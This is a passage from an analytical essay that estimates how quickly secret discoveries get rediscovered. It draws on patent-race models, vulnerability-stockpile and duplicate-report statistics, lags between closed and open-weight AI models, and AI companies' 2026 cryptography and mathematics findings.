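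Song and Zhao show that the only equilibrium in which both firms behave alike has three periods. A firm discloses an early success, withholds a later one, and eventually quits if it has found nothing. Early on, the rival will probably stay for some time and may solve the problem too, so the firm discloses to collect the reward while it can. Shortly before the rival would quit, the firm withholds its success because disclosing it would keep the rival competing for the final product.

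In one numerical example, two firms initially believe there is an 80% chance that a problem is solvable. If it is, each solves it at a rate of 1 a year. At the lower of two research costs, the firms disclose any success in the first 16 months, withhold any success in the next ten weeks or so, and then quit. At the higher cost, they quit after only three and a half months, and again withhold any success in the last ten weeks or so before quitting.

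The length of that period depends on the rewards and the rates of success. In the example, the final product is worth a fifth as much as the first solution. If they were worth the same, and research were cheap enough to keep the firms in the race, a firm would withhold successes during the last 11 months before quitting. A valuable next step therefore encourages firms to keep the previous one secret, as in Kim and Poggi's model.

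When a firm solves the problem at the start of the ten-week period, its rival has about a 17% chance of solving it before one of them finishes the product or the rival quits. If the rival quits, its hazard falls to zero, but a finder who assumed that the rate of 1 a year would continue would expect rediscovery after a year on average. The hazard stays at zero only because the model doesn't let firms return, and real laboratories can reopen a project.

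### What rivals infer from silence

Silence may mean that nobody has succeeded or that somebody has and is hiding it. How rivals interpret it depends on what they were unsure about. In Song and Zhao's model, firms are unsure whether the problem can be solved, and silence makes them more pessimistic. In the example with cheaper research, their belief that it is solvable falls from 80% to 21% after 16 months without an announcement, and to 18% by the time they quit. This belief falls more slowly once firms begin to withhold discoveries, because silence is then weaker evidence of failure.

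The firms in Kim and Poggi's model know that the new technology can be found, so they suspect that a silent rival already has it. In the earlier example, firm B would put the chance that its rival has the technology at 33% after one year and 45% after two. That chance never exceeds 60%, however long the race lasts, because a rival with the technology would probably have finished the product by then.

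That limit exists because outsiders can see the finished product. If the discovery led to nothing outsiders could see, B would have no such evidence and its estimate would keep rising, to 70% after two years and 95% after five. A secret that leaves no visible trace can therefore make rivals more suspicious over time than one that should soon lead to a visible product.

Suspicion also changes how hard rivals work. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs, can vary their effort at any time and cannot see each other's progress. A firm still working on the first breakthrough grows more convinced that it is behind and gradually reduces its effort. Once it makes that breakthrough, its effort jumps and then keeps rising, because it suspects that the two firms are level.

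When a first breakthrough is kept secret, the hazard of rediscovery falls slowly as the unsuccessful rival becomes discouraged. But a rival who does rediscover it becomes a stronger competitor for the next step.

Kocourek then lets firms prove that they have succeeded without revealing how, for example by publishing a video of a working prototype. Proof discourages a rival who has not made the first breakthrough and spurs on one who has. In his numerical results, firms reveal their success at once when breakthroughs are hard to make, since the rival is then probably still far behind, and never reveal it when breakthroughs are easy.

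This differs from Choi's result that news of a success can encourage a rival, because Kocourek's rival already knows how difficult the problem is and learns only that it is behind.

Silence can also be hard to interpret because a leader may have different reasons for it. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader whose early results may be good or bad. Disclosing them helps the follower but also shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit. When the two final products would compete only weakly and development costs are moderate, a leader with poor results abandons the project and says nothing, while one with promising results discloses them. A leader with very good results may also say nothing, because disclosure would help the follower too much. The follower then cannot tell whether a silent leader has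 failed or is doing extremely well.

When competition is stronger and costs are moderate, the leader in Gill's model always continues and never discloses. The follower knows this, so it takes silence as a sign that the leader is still working and drops out unless its own results are good. Secrecy therefore reduces the number of searchers here, whereas in the simple race at the start of this section it kept every rival searching.

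## Measured rediscovery of software vulnerabilities

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as run code on someone else's computer. People who find one often keep it secret. Intelligence agencies do so to spy, criminals to steal, and well-meaning finders to give the software's makers time to prepare a fix. These secretly held flaws are the best-measured kind of withheld discovery.

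Researchers can usually tell when two people have found the same flaw, because it sits at a particular place in a particular program. With patents, the answer depended heavily on how researchers counted. Software makers also log each report with a date and mark duplicates. At least one private group has shown researchers its list of secret flaws, including those nobody else had found.

### Estimating the rate from the number of flaws

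Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the public gains when researchers find flaws and report them. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users install the fix late or never. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw too. Let C₁ be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, C₂ the extra cost of any secret attacks before it, and p the probability of rediscovery. If every rediscoverer is an attacker, reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only when

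p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁.

If the secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that every undiscovered flaw in a program is equally likely to be the next one found. Each flaw's hazard rate is then the number found per year divided by the number that remain. Researchers found 111 flaws in Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 in just under seven years, or about 16 a year. Each remaining flaw therefore had a hazard rate of about 0.16 a year if 100 remained, or 0.016 if 1,000 did.

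Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so Rescorla looked for signs that they were running out. If a program has few flaws, discoveries should become rarer as it ages. He saw no clear slowdown in four operating systems, including NT 4.0, which suggested that they had many flaws and that rediscovery was rare.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected that Rescorla's data did not account for the number of people searching. If more people search each year, the number of vulnerabilities found can hold steady even as fewer remain. Ozment built a cleaner data set for one version of the OpenBSD operating system and found signs that its vulnerabilities were running out. His later work with Stuart Schechter confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower.

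Ozment also looked directly for rediscoveries, in Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his rediscovery rate as just under 8% of flaws for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft could credit only people who reported a flaw before the bulletin came out, so these rediscoveries all happened while it was still preparing a fix.

That is hard to reconcile with a huge pool of flaws that searchers sample at random. Rescorla himself noted that if people tended to find flaws in a set order, somebody else would soon find a withheld one. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, looks like such a case. According to Herr and colleagues, it went unnoticed for three years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014. At a constant rate of one discovery every three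 years, the chance of a second within a week of the first is 0.6%. But Heartbleed, like other famous cases, is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Fourteen years of a private stockpile

The best data on long-held secrets come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The study used records of 207 *exploits*, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. The records came from a private group with the cover name BUSBY, whose products governments use. The group had found nearly all of the flaws itself since 2002. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching public sources for signs that somebody else had found it.

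By March 2016, other people had published 75 of the 207. BUSBY had published eight itself, 79 were still unknown to the public, and the status of 24 was uncertain. The remaining 21 no longer existed because the software's makers had removed the flaws while rewriting the code, apparently without noticing them. A scientific result does not face this competing risk, since a theorem stays true. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose more exploits to code changes than to independent rediscovery.

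For the survival analysis, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or published by others. Of these, 63 had been published, and the other 64 were censored because they were still secret. A quarter of secrets ended within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years.

Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean lifetime directly because so many of the vulnerabilities were still secret. They therefore assumed a constant hazard and estimated it at 0.145 a year, which gives the study's best-known figure, an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years).

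They also checked whether some kinds of flaw stay secret longer than others. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, lasted 6.5 years on average, and those in closed programs lasted 6.9. Neither this difference nor those for the other characteristics they tested were statistically significant, but with only 63 endings, the study could have missed small or moderate effects.

BUSBY also bought nine exploits from outsiders. Code revisions removed two of the underlying flaws, and other people published the remaining seven after an average of 1.4 years. Seven cases are very few, but in each the seller also knew about the flaw, so at least one more person could have leaked it.

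### Whether a constant rate fits

An exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years has quartiles of 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years, compared with the measured 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5. This close match is a weak test because the mean came from fitting the curve to the same data, so the comparison checks only the curve's shape. The last quartile also depends on very little evidence, because Ablon and Bogart were still following only three exploits after nine years, and one of those then stopped being secret.

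The early years are more informative. The last column of the table below gives an alternative in which 12% of flaws are easy to find, with a hazard of 3 a year, and the other 88% have a hazard of 0.115 a year.

| Time since BUSBY found the flaw | Still secret, measured | Still secret, constant rate of 0.145 | Still secret, mix of easy and hard flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 87% | 79% |
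| 2 years | 71% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 years | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| 5 years | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 8 years | 33% | 31% | 35% |

A constant rate predicts too few endings in the first year. Ablon and Bogart's yearly counts imply a hazard of about 0.23 in the first year and 0.115 after that. Chance alone would rarely produce a twofold difference with this many endings. Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard to be roughly constant but acknowledged that their curve was too high for the first two years.

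The mixture fits better, as it should with more numbers to adjust. The better fit could also reflect easy secrets ending first, as in the earlier pooled example, or BUSBY sometimes finding a flaw while others were already searching the same part of the program. Either way, a new secret in this collection had a 21% chance of ending within a year, while one that had survived its first year was expected to last almost nine more.

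### Why RAND's yearly figure is lower

Ablon and Bogart also reported that outsiders find about 5.8% of a given stockpile within a year. That corresponds to a hazard of 0.059 a year and a mean wait of 17 years, which seems to contradict their own average of 6.9 years. With a constant hazard, a 6.9-year average would imply a rate of 0.145 a year, and the stockpile would lose 13.5% a year.

The lower figure instead measures the median share of the stockpile lost in a year. To calculate it, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year periods and removed the published flaws at the end of each. In a typical year, more than a quarter of the stockpile consisted of flaws that code revisions had removed or whose status was uncertain. These made the stockpile larger without adding to the count of rediscoveries. The median also gives little weight to the worst years, and losses varied a great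 deal from year to year.

The problem gets worse with shorter periods. The median loss was 0.87% over 90 days and zero over 30 days, because in most months nobody published any of the flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* used the 90-day figure as the risk in a flaw's first 90 days. The first-year hazard of 0.23 gives a risk of about 5.6% for those 90 days, more than six times as high.

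Lawfare also points out a more basic limit, which is that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry most about hostile agencies that find the same flaws and keep them secret. No public record would show those rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart assumed that public finds could stand in for them, and called that assumption weak. Rival agencies may find more of each other's flaws than the public finds suggest, because they use similar methods, or fewer, because each needs only a few flaws in any one program.

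A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency provides limited evidence about a real government stockpile. According to Herr and colleagues, the leak included five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had already found and the software's makers had fixed. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

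### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr and colleagues used a much larger source, the reports that software makers receive. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties reported it, and they limited their data almost entirely to flaws the makers rated high or critical in severity.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser), 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
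| Android (phone operating system), 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser), 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version, which Schneier (2017) announced that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a rate of 15–20%. For Chrome, Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Google's database, but some of those duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. They checked the records by hand and published a revision in October that lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

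They still counted a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's testing system and an outsider had found it. That seems reasonable because attackers can use similar tools.

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because the project's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, although a second was widely reported. Other errors push the rates up. Some people report the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward, and two finders who appear separate may have worked together.

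### Turning the shares into hazard rates

A share of 12.7% means an accumulated hazard of 0.136. As with the protein data, the yearly rate depends on how long each flaw was open to rediscovery, usually until a fix came out. If the makers took a year on average to publish a fix, the hazard would be about 0.14 a year, almost the same as RAND's. It would be 0.54 if they took three months and 1.6 if they took one month. Herr and colleagues do not give these times, but someone connected with OpenSSL told them that an open-source project might take as little as seven days.

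The early reports are therefore the most useful. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of flaws within a month of the first report, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The first-month figure implies a hazard of at least 0.86 a year. The true hazard could be higher because some flaws were fixed within days, which left less than a month for anyone to report them again. Most of the flaws had probably been fixed by the later months, so the near-absence of later duplicates doesn't mean that rediscovery stopped.

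Putting both studies on the same scale gives the following comparison.

| Evidence | Share rediscovered | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY, constant rate | 13.5% in a year | 0.145 |
| BUSBY, first year | 21% in a year | 0.23 |
| BUSBY, later years | 11% in a year | 0.115 |
| Chrome, first three months | 9.5% in three months | at least 0.40 |
| Android, first three months | 20.2% in three months | at least 0.90 |

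Herr and colleagues found the gap between the two studies striking, especially over 90 days, where they compared their rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android with RAND's figure of less than 1%. However, RAND's survival data imply a rate of 5.6% for a new flaw. The Chrome rate is about twice that, and the Android rate is about four times that.

### Why the rates still differ

Part of the remaining gap comes from who was searching. Google pays outsiders for flaws in Chrome and Android, and its own staff and machines search too. A second report from any of them counts as a rediscovery. In RAND's data, a rediscovery counted only if the second finder published the flaw or mentioned it publicly. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that others found one of the team's flaws less than once a year.

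The studies also sampled different flaws. The data from Herr and colleagues include only flaws that somebody found and chose to report, so the sample leans towards flaws that are easy to find. BUSBY's researchers selected flaws that they could turn into working exploits, some of which nobody else found in more than a decade. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, suggest that severity also affects rediscovery. Its users reported 16.9% of the most severe flaws more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades.

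Finders also influence each other. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody announces a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to search the same part. Some said that an expert can find a flaw from just a hint about where it lies. Several of the Android duplicates are connected with a group of flaws that received heavy publicity in 2015, when the data begin. This may help explain why Android has the highest rate, and some of its rediscoveries were therefore not fully independent.

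Someone withholding a discovery can use these differences to choose a starting rate. BUSBY's rate of 0.1 to 0.2 a year suits a result that took unusual skill in an area few others are searching. The Chrome and Android rates are a better guide when many people are searching the same area for a reward, or when news has just drawn them to it.

### Duplicate reports since AI tools joined the search

All these measurements were made before large language models could find serious flaws. In spring 2026, during a discussion among open-source maintainers on a public security mailing list, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during *embargoes*. An embargo is an agreed period in which the finder and the software's maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

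Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, a widely used file-sharing program he helps develop, were being reported more than once. If Samba's flaws are open to rediscovery for about as long as those in the 2017 data, a share of one third implies a rediscovery hazard about three times as high as a share of 12.7% does.

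This is one developer's impression of one project, and Samba was not in the earlier data, so the threefold rise is only a rough indication. The duplicates could also reflect more people searching, better tools, or many people running similar tools on the same code. Bagnall added that the invalid reports had so far all been wrong in different ways. If the tools were producing the same output for everyone, the false alarms would probably be duplicated too. The duplicates therefore seem to come from real flaws that current tools can easily find.

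The yearly rate again depends on the time allowed for a second report. Ozment describes a 45-day deadline for fixes that used to be set by CERT/CC, an organization that mediates between finders and software makers. If a third of Samba's flaws receive a second report within 45 days, the hazard rate is 3.3 a year. The chance of rediscovery would then be 12% during a two-week embargo and 56% during a 90-day one. These figures leave out rediscoveries by attackers, who don't send reports.

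One participant in the discussion concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as "already publicly known", and Lang cited the duplicates as support. On this view, an embargo mostly keeps users from learning about a flaw that attackers may already know.

Bagnall countered that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix or announcement, so it is more important for all distributors of a program to release their fixes together. If one releases its fix early, attackers can use it against the other distributors' customers. Releasing together requires some period of secrecy, however short.

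AI tools raise the hazard rate and shorten the adoption lag, which have opposite effects on the delay gained. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. With that lag and a hazard of 1.1 a year, secrecy would delay attackers by about ten months on average. Tripling the hazard to 3.3 cuts the delay to three months. If AI also reduces the lag from 22 days to one, the delay rises by only about 19 days.

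If the rediscovery rate tripled for BUSBY's older secret vulnerabilities, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3. But the flaws that AI tools find are limited to those the tools can detect, and BUSBY may include many that they would miss. The rate could also fall again once maintainers have fixed most of the flaws that current tools can find, then jump when better tools arrive.

Bagnall doubted that every project needs the same policy. Some of his colleagues seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to large cloud systems, while their own workstations install new versions of smaller programs automatically. A sudden announcement does much less harm when users receive the fix within hours. He wrote that Samba was carrying on more or less as before while looking for ways to streamline its process.

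## How quickly AI findings have been matched by others

Software makers log the date of each report they receive, but nobody keeps such a record for AI research methods. Outsiders therefore tend to judge how long a secret method will last by how far behind the company's rivals are. This confuses the *capability lag*, the time until a rival has a model that performs as well, with the time to rediscovery, the time until a rival finds the particular method the company withheld. Anyone can calculate the capability lag from test scores and release dates, but the time to rediscovery is much harder to observe because a company that works out a competitor's secret has little reason to announce it.

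### Why the two times differ

A model's performance depends on computing power and many methods, so a rival can make up for one missing method with something else. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, gives figures that show how quickly this can happen. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers of the leading models have also been increasing the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year. The two combined give a gain of about fifteenfold a year.

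At that pace, a secret method that cuts the computing power needed by a factor f is worth

12 × ln f/ln 15 months

of ordinary progress. A method that halves the computing power is worth about three months, and one that cuts it to a tenth is worth about ten. A rival without the first method would trail by three months and might go on trailing by three months for years without ever finding it. In that case the capability lag is much shorter than the time to rediscovery.

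The lag can also be longer, because a rival may know the method but lack the resources to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a laboratory that immediately knew how to reproduce a competitor's innovation would need a new training run, which might take three months, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime.

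### How far behind open-weight models are

The best-measured lags are those of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

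Other groups have made similar comparisons for particular skills or on different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked at cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the general gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

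| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
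| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that some open models do better on well-known tests than in general. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag then grew by one day every day. The figure for open models will drop when somebody releases a better open model.

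All these lags start from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For a withheld discovery, the lag should start from that earlier date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build complete software attacks by itself, and Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic had already been using Mythos internally for about a month before the announcement, so the full lag was closer to six months.

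### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with a paper on its training method. Raschka puts R1's lag at release at 130 days, the time since o1's release.

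OpenAI had known of the method for much longer than that. Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that the project behind o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023. A rival first published a working method about fourteen months later, a delay more than three times as long as the capability lag.

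Even the fourteen months is a rough figure. Q* may have been an early version that lacked important parts. OpenAI has not published o1's method, so outsiders cannot check how closely R1's resembles it. Other companies may have found the method earlier and kept quiet. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it.

Epoch AI reports that after o1 became public, several laboratories followed with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. It estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, OpenAI gained almost no lead over Anthropic by withholding the method after the announcement, since Anthropic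 might have needed two weeks to use the method even if it had been published.

Epoch AI compares the o1 case to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. The case fits the earlier point that news of a success can restart or speed up a search. It can't show how large the effect is, because base models were also improving and computing power growing throughout those months.

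The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 is a similar case. Google DeepMind had demonstrated the program and outlined its design but had not yet published the details. Within seven months, a small academic team built a program called RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The team knew some main features of AlphaFold 2's design, such as its use of attention, a technique that lets a model weigh different parts of its input. They did not know the exact architecture or the training innovations, and they came close to its performance without recovering the whole method.

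### What copying from a model's outputs can contribute

Commey counts distillation, which is copying a model from its outputs, among the ways a model can spread. Distillation transfers skill without revealing how the first company produced that skill. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training another Chinese company's smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own model, R1. The table gives some of the scores Epoch AI reports.

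| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Copying works much better for some skills than for others. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that copying cuts the computing power a rival needs across a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. By the earlier formula, a threefold reduction equals nearly five months of ordinary progress. A company that trails by three months with copying might therefore trail by about eight without it. Buck and Anders make the same point about open-weight models. The developers of these models probably copied a good deal,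 so the gap in performance probably understates how far behind their methods are.

It is uncertain how much R1 owed to copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include distillation from reasoning models among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success. Some analysts have looked for unusual words that different companies' models share, and their results suggest that DeepSeek trained first on OpenAI's outputs and later on Google's. Epoch AI is not sure how much weight to give this evidence. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that broad reasoning skill usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. On that view, copying could have sped up DeepSeek's work, but DeepSeek would still have had to find a training method.

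GLM-5.3 arrived only five months after Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was withheld from the public, which limits copying. GLM-5.3's developer could still have learned from the outputs of other companies' public models, so the case doesn't give a clean estimate of the lag without copying.

### How AI methods leak

For a withheld AI method, leaks may matter as much as rediscovery. A company can keep a model's parameters on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain these methods. They drew partly on a workshop with 20 experts, who rated the human routes, such as recruiting an insider or exploiting careless talk, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of adversary.

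An idea can be very valuable and still easy to steal. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough that participants thought it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A long training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal. The risk also depends on how many people need a method for their work and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. Outsiders can easily notice that a model reasons before answering, as o1 did, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

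Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long a method stays valuable, which they say ranges from weeks to years. A method's shelf life can end because another party discovers it independently or because something better replaces it. Replacement is like the code changes that removed some of BUSBY's flaws, since both can make a secret worthless even if nobody else finds it.

The experts judged whether each route was feasible, not how often anyone succeeds with it, so their judgments don't give a hazard rate for leaks. Lowering the leak rate is also expensive. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication, all of which would slow the company's own research.

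### What inside knowledge is worth

In May 2026, Buck and Anders asked how much an outsider would gain by joining a leading AI company. Buck's median guess is that joining would be as useful as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. He says this is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, though nobody has done a proper survey.

Buck was valuing information by how much it helps make AI safer, so his figure does not mean that a secret lasts 2.5 months on average, which would be a hazard of 4.8 a year. He considers methods and architectures the least important part of what insiders know, behind safety practices and early knowledge of what new models can do. He is also a well-connected outsider who hears rumours, so his figure leaves out whatever has already leaked to people like him.

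Some of his examples lasted much longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. He thinks companies now release models sooner because competition is stronger, but he expects secrecy to increase again if one company pulls far ahead.

Another of Buck's examples is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them. He does not say whether they found the laws independently or heard about them.

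### Recovering an idea from its references

More systematic evidence comes from asking AI systems to repeat discoveries that people have already made. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave language models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a scientific paper cites, and asked for five different proposals for the paper's idea. The models did not see the paper, anything published on or after its publication date, or the names of the cited works' journals. Another language model compared each proposal with the paper's title and abstract. A proposal counted as a match only if it had the same core idea, not just the same topic.

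The test covered 643 papers, 120 from a leading machine-learning conference and the rest from *Nature* journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics. For seven single models, the share of matching proposals ranged from 3.4% to 15.0%, depending on the model and the field. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 13.3%.

Chen and colleagues also built a pipeline from the four best models. Each model made five proposals, received criticism from the others, and could then revise its own. A tournament judged by the models then chose five of the twenty proposals. On average, 36.0% of the chosen proposals matched, and the share ranged from 22.9% in machine learning to 41.6% in medicine.

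A model might match a paper because it memorized the paper in training, so Chen and colleagues separately examined the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, their estimate of the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. On these papers, the pipeline's match rate was 31.1% and the best single model's was 12.4%. If the estimate is right, memorization cannot explain these matches. The pipeline's rate was 8.5 percentage points higher on the older papers. Memorization may explain part of that difference, but the two groups also had different mixes of fields.

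Like the share of proteins that two teams solved, these match rates have no unit of time, so they are not hazard rates. A rediscovery rate would need at least three factors:

λ = attempts a year × chance of picking the right idea × chance of making it work.

If a searcher using one of the best single models makes five proposals and tests one at random, that proposal has about a 15% chance of containing the right idea. If half of the tests of right ideas succeed, each attempt has about a 7% chance of rediscovering the result. Rediscovery then takes about 14 years on average at one attempt a year, and a little over three months at fifty independent attempts a year. Only the 15% comes from the benchmark, and the estimated time depends mostly on the number of attempts.

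Even the 15% may be too high for a real search. Researchers choose a paper's references after they have the idea, so the reference list is a strong hint, and a rival who doesn't know what has been withheld has no such list. The pipeline's proposals were also about twice as long as the single models', which may have made matches more likely, and nobody has checked the AI judges against human ones. On the other hand, a real searcher can run experiments and learn from the results, and companies have released stronger models than those available for the test in July 2026.

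### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the best recent case of a deliberately withheld discovery, mentioned at the start, two AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks with the US government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

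The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

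Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They plan to move their systems to newer, unaffected cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They defended their testing by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

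The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It also does not say that the two companies found the same weaknesses. If each broke a different system, neither rediscovered the other's result, although their success would still suggest that such results are achievable.

A later report, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), summarizes a *New York Times* article based on unnamed sources. According to the summary, Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography, a common way of protecting data online, in October, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. "Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI knew what Anthropic had found, or at least that Anthropic had found something. The joint statement's "separately" suggests otherwise, but OpenAI could still have heard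 a rumour or picked up a hint from the shared talks with the government.

If the months are right, the gap was between one day and two months. If it was one month and OpenAI found the result independently, the simplest estimate of OpenAI's hazard rate is 12 a year. But with only one observation and very little prior information, the range is very wide, with an 80% chance that the true mean wait is between about two weeks and nine and a half months. Selection bias also matters, because a weakness that only one company had found might still be secret.

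The announcements themselves may help others find the weaknesses sooner. Before December, an outside researcher could reasonably doubt that AI would find serious weaknesses in established cryptography, but now everyone knows that it has. The companies said that the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. That reassures users, but it also lets rivals skip those standards in their search. If the report about elliptic curves is correct, rivals also know roughly where to look.

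### Mathematical results released in pairs

The same two companies have matched each other in mathematics, where outsiders can read both results. In November 2026 each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem that had been open for 47 years. VP ≠ VNP means that certain formulas can't be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the release times as 5:43 and 9:30 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November, which puts Anthropic first by 3 hours and 47 minutes.

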